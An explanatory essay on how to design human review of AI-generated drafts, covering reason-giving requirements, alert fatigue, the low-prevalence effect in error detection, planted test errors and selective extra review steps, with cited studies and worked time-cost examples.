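Typing reasons also takes time, about five and a half hours per 1,000 drafts if each reason takes 20 seconds. If the requirement prevents 7.5 errors per 1,000 drafts, as the new screen did in the earlier invented example, that is about 44 minutes of typing per prevented error. That would be worthwhile for a clinic, but the estimate assumes that the requirement keeps working, and people tend to pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it.

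### When only a rejection needs a reason

Asking for a reason only when the reviewer rejects the AI's work makes approval the easier choice, even when the draft is wrong. An organisation may do this because developers want to know what went wrong and managers want to discourage arbitrary overrides.

The antibiotic alert was deliberately one-sided. Clinicians had to type an explanation only if they departed from the guideline. The designers wanted fewer departures, and departures fell in the larger trial. Requiring a reason only for departing from an AI draft would probably also reduce departures, including justified ones. This is an inference from a different setting, since the trial involved no AI drafts and didn't compare a one-sided requirement with one that applied to both choices.

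The account of reliance as a weighing of effort against reward predicts the same thing. Suppose that a reviewer has read a draft and suspects an error. Rewriting the draft would take three minutes, and sending out an error would cost the reviewer an hour, as in the earlier example. A reviewer who counts only their own time should rewrite when:

chance of an error > (minutes to rewrite + minutes to justify rejecting − minutes to justify approving) ÷ minutes lost per missed error

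If a reason takes one minute to type, the rule about who must give one changes the threshold.

| Who must give a reason | Rewriting is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% |
| Only reviewers who reject | 6.7% |
| Only reviewers who approve | 3.3% |
| Everyone | 5% |

Requiring a reason that takes a minute to write makes only a modest difference. But if rejecting a draft means filling in a form and getting a supervisor's agreement, and this takes ten minutes, the threshold for rejecting rises to about a 22% chance of a serious error. A reviewer who put the chance at 20% would then save time by sending the draft.

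The risk of blame may also push reviewers towards approval. A reviewer who rejects a draft and gives a reason is on record with a claim that could later prove wrong, whereas one who approves a faulty draft can point out that the tool wrote it. The time calculation leaves this out, so the pull towards approval may be stronger than the table suggests.

Requiring a reason only for approvals has the opposite problem, because it encourages needless rejections or, if edited drafts don't count as approved, trivial edits. A reviewer who can avoid typing a reason by changing "Dear" to "Hello" will soon learn to do so, and the frequent edits will make them look careful in the logs.

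Requiring an answer whichever option the reviewer chooses avoids biasing the decision. The screen could ask "What did you check?" whether the reviewer approves, edits or rejects the draft, so that answering takes about the same effort each time. An organisation that only wants to improve the tool doesn't need to delay the reviewer, because software can compare the rejected draft with the text that replaced it. If the organisation also needs an explanation, it can ask for one after the corrected text has gone out and let the reviewer skip the question.

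## Deciding which drafts get an extra step, and for how long

An extra step adds time to every draft, including those with no errors. If a reviewer handles 200 drafts a day, a 40-second step on each adds 2 hours 13 minutes, more than a quarter of an eight-hour day. The added time stays the same from day to day, but the benefit tends to shrink, because people pay less attention to a prompt they have seen many times and miss more errors when errors are rare.

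### Prompts that people stop reading

Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, can ask users to approve each command before it runs. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But when Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the tool and replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may be because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check.

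About 62% of users have at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a whole class of commands.

Attention also fades when prompts appear only a few times a day. In a three-week field experiment, 102 students installed phone apps and saw about five permission warnings per working day. They knew which permissions ruled an app out, such as recording through the microphone at any time. At first they rejected 87% of the apps that requested one. By the end, students who always saw the same warning rejected 55%, and those whose warning kept changing in appearance rejected 76%. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so some may have decided the warnings didn't matter.

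Hospitals call this problem alert fatigue. Their software warns doctors about allergies, duplicate drugs and dangerous combinations, and doctors can override the warnings. In two Saudi hospitals, clinicians overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. For inpatients, the software issued more than three alerts per drug ordered. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, cites a study of two large medical centres where the override rate for drug-allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

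Overriding an alert can be the right decision. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A doctor would have been right to dismiss about 44 of the 48, but might also have dismissed the other four because they looked the same. In the sample of Saudi alerts that researchers assessed, drug-allergy alerts were among those that clinicians most often overrode wrongly. The hospital with 48 alerts per admission switched to more selective criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75%. Clinicians accepted the remaining alerts more readily, though the review gives no figure for the improvement.

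Web browser warnings have remained more effective. *Alice in Warningland*, which covers more than 25 million warnings shown in 2013, found that users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites and a quarter of Chrome's. But they continued past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about invalid security certificates, according to Bitdefender's *users more aware of browser security warnings study finds*. Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, surveyed over 6,000 people as they encountered real warnings. People's reasons for obeying or ignoring them varied with the context, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated.

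The difference is probably because warnings about malicious sites are rare and usually justified, while hospital doctors see drug alerts all day and most are irrelevant. An extra step on every AI draft would resemble the drug alerts.

### When errors become rare

Even without prompts, people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe and colleagues first measured this by having people search images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

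Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could tell them from other items about as well as when targets were common, but they were much more willing to answer "nothing there". Professionals (radiologists and airport screeners) did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the published average may be too high.

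The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Congratulating people on each correct approval in a review screen might therefore make them less watchful.

If drafts behave like these images, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as AI improves, but fewer errors should get through in total. By Wolfe's figures, people would miss 35 targets in 1,000 images if 500 were present, and three if ten were present. Someone who assumed that reviewers would still miss only 7% in the second case would predict 0.7 missed errors per 1,000 drafts instead of three.

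Reading a letter differs from scanning an image, and none of these experiments used AI drafts. But Biro and colleagues suspected that a run of sound drafts had made the physicians in their study less vigilant.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of images with many targets and giving feedback during them, but it also increased false alarms. Slowing people down did not help, which is another reason to doubt that a plain delay will keep reviewers alert.

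### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Airport security already uses a version of the bursts. Software known as threat image projection inserts a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag, and a screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard must take more training. Many countries require the system, but its performance data are classified, so outsiders can't tell how much it improves detection.

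In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by having students search for a letter T among similar shapes. One real display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed 50 planted Ts in with 250 real displays and pointed out each planted T afterwards, students found more of the real Ts, with almost no increase in false alarms.

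The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In a later experiment, people looked for both Ts and Os, and 80% of the planted targets were the same letter. In the real displays, detection of the letter planted more often rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. When the researchers never planted one of the letters, people got no better at finding it. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had met most often and didn't examine more of the display, which may explain these results.

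The errors an office plants in drafts to measure the catch rate can also serve as practice, provided they cover every kind of error that matters and the screen shows reviewers what they missed. An office that plants only wrong doses may train its reviewers to look for wrong doses without helping them notice missing warnings. In Becker's experiments, planting targets without feedback also helped, but only for the kind of target that appeared often.

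Becker's ratio would add a lot of work in an office, with 40 planted drafts on top of 200 real ones. A handful a day is more realistic, but Becker and colleagues didn't test a rate that low. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* offers some contrary evidence from medicine, reporting in its subtitle that inserting catch trials (planted cases) "does not improve sensitivity over double screening". Double screening is a demanding alternative, so planted cases might still be better than nothing.

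### Adding the step only to some drafts

If extra steps become less effective with repetition, a designer can reserve them for the drafts that need them most. The choice can depend on the stakes, the tool's estimate of how likely its output is to be wrong, or the reviewer's record.

Stakes are the simplest to define because an office can write a rule, such as requiring the extra step for every reply that mentions a drug dose or a child's symptoms but not for appointment reminders. People already adjust to stakes to some extent. In one emergency department, doctors overrode 57% of drug alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill, according to *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*.

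*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a design called selective friction, which always shows the AI's prediction and adds a yellow flag when the model's uncertainty falls within a set range. The design assumes that the uncertainty scores are accurate and that users have learned what the flag means. In a drafting tool, it would miss mistakes where the model's uncertainty is low. A conflict between the draft and the record is a better trigger where software can detect one.

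Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, used people's quiz scores to decide when to add an extra step. The 100 participants first took a short quiz, then answered 60 multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, maths, computer science and biology, with a button that revealed an AI's answer. In one group, anyone who had scored higher than the AI on a topic had to click a second button to see its answers on that topic, next to a reminder of both scores.

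People in this group looked at fewer AI answers, and their accuracy barely changed. They also looked at fewer answers in biology, where nobody had qualified for the second click. They rated the AI as less accurate on every topic, so the reminders seem to have lowered their opinion of it in general. On a review screen, this spillover could help if it makes people read the other drafts more carefully, or hurt if it makes them reject sound ones. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely, because it recorded clicks and final answers but not what people thought before they saw the AI's answer.

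In newer experiments, reported in *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason triggered the extra step based on how much participants trusted the AI at that moment. Each participant made 30 decisions. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer, gave a final answer, learned the right one and then rated their trust from 0 to 10. When doctors diagnosing written cases disagreed with the AI and it was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower.

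The researchers then showed people reasons why the AI might be wrong, but only when trust was above 8. This reduced overreliance at those moments by 10% to 23%, among both doctors and laypeople. Showing the reasons every time helped less, and in one setting people did worse than with no reasons. A forced ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced overreliance, but the researchers tested it only on laypeople answering science questions. No group had a pause on every question, so the experiment doesn't show whether an occasional pause works better than a constant one.

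Few offices could copy this trigger. Participants' trust ratings predicted their behaviour partly because they learned the right answer every time, which reviewers rarely do. When the researchers tried to infer trust from behaviour alone, the estimates weren't good enough to use.

A reviewer's catch rate on seeded errors is a more practical trigger for extra steps, but it takes a lot of data to estimate. Someone who catches six out of ten might have a true catch rate anywhere between about 30% and 80%. An office should collect several months of results before it gives one person more steps than another.

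### Using AI less without checking it better

Collins and colleagues reduced how often people looked at the AI's answers. This is different from getting people to notice which answers are wrong, though the two are especially easy to confuse in studies of writing.

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, 149 people from India and the United States wrote short texts, such as a piece about a favourite food or a request for leave, while an AI suggested the next few words. Before writing, some saw a bar chart of the AI's "values", which the researchers got by asking GPT-4o 15 questions from an international survey. Others first answered the questions themselves, and some of those saw their own answers beside the AI's.

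The share of the final text that came from the AI fell by an average of 20% across the three versions. Only the version with the chart alone produced a significant fall, from 36% to 24%. Texts in that group were also less alike. No group accepted a significantly smaller share of the suggestions.

The chart is practical because people see it once and then write without interruption. But the study didn't measure how many errors people caught. People can't be wrong about their favourite food, and most of the AI's suggestions were neutral with respect to the values in the chart. Writers who used less of the AI's text may have improved their work or turned down good suggestions.

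For a reviewer, the equivalent would be a notice about the tool's weaknesses that leads to more rewriting. To find out whether that rewriting is useful, an office has to count errors caught and needless rejections separately.

### Who benefits

Extra steps seem to help people who like to think hard the most, a trait called need for cognition. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the forcing designs did more for people high in this trait. Forcing failed particularly among people low in it in the psychiatric trial that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite. In the experiments on partial explanations, people high in need for cognition gained more from the explanations.

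Paying people to look for errors may have the same limitation. In *Bias in Algorithm‐Assisted Decision‐Making*, Li and Fan offered people an incentive to find and correct biased predictions. The incentive reduced bias without reducing accuracy, but people high in need for cognition responded more strongly.

The four results agree across different tasks, though the effect could be smaller than it looks, since researchers have more reason to report a difference between groups than its absence. An office would do better to use its staff's catch rates than a personality questionnaire, because catch rates are a more direct guide. For reviewers who gain little from being made to think, it makes more sense to reduce the work of checking, for instance by quoting source lines, though none of these experiments shows that this closes the gap between reviewers.

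Most of the evidence on forcing steps comes from paid online participants who work through a few dozen items in one sitting. They have little expertise and nothing at stake beyond a small bonus. Professionals know more and answer for their mistakes, which may be why the veterinary radiologists kept their first readings when the public did not. But the professionals in the rare-target experiments were no less affected than novices, and doctors in *Adjust for Trust* relied too much on the AI when they trusted it.

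Online experiments also can't show whether an extra step still helps after months of use. The best available evidence on that is the antibiotic trial, which followed clinicians in real practices for 18 months and still found a benefit from requiring them to give a reason. Its alert appeared only when an order conflicted with a guideline, so the trial supports adding a step to selected drafts more than adding one to every draft.

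### A time budget

Suppose that ten of the invented office's 200 daily drafts are faulty, that reviewers normally catch 40% of errors, and that the 40-second step raises this to 60%. Suppose also that a tool ranks the drafts by risk, and that the riskiest 15% contain 60% of the errors.

| | Step on every draft | Step on the riskiest 15% | Adding the other 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with the step | 200 | 30 | 170 |
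| Minutes per day | 133 | 20 | 113 |
| Faulty drafts among them | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Extra errors caught per day | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Minutes per extra error caught | 67 | 17 | 142 |

The selective step provides 60% of the benefit in 15% of the time. Extending it to the remaining drafts takes 142 minutes for each extra error caught, which might still be worthwhile if an error could kill someone.

The table assumes that the step works equally well whether it is used on every draft or only on selected ones. If using it on every draft made it routine, and it raised the catch rate by only ten points, it would catch one extra error a day. The selective step would then catch more errors in less than a sixth of the time.

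How accurately the tool ranks drafts by risk matters just as much. If the 15% of drafts rated riskiest contained only 30% of the errors, catching each additional error would take 33 minutes. An office can check the ranking by auditing a random sample of the drafts that the tool rated as safe.

Reviewers might also assume that drafts without the step are fine. If their catch rate on the other 170 drafts fell from 40% to 10%, they would miss 1.2 more errors a day, which would cancel the gain. Adding the step to a random one in 20 of those drafts might help prevent this, though none of these experiments tested it. Any draft might then get the step, and the extra checking would take about six minutes a day.

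The office should also decide in advance when to drop or change the step. Every few months, it can test how many seeded errors people catch with and without the step. Once the two catch rates are about the same, the step only takes up time. Changing how the step looks may make it effective again for a while, as a new look slowed the decline among the students installing apps.
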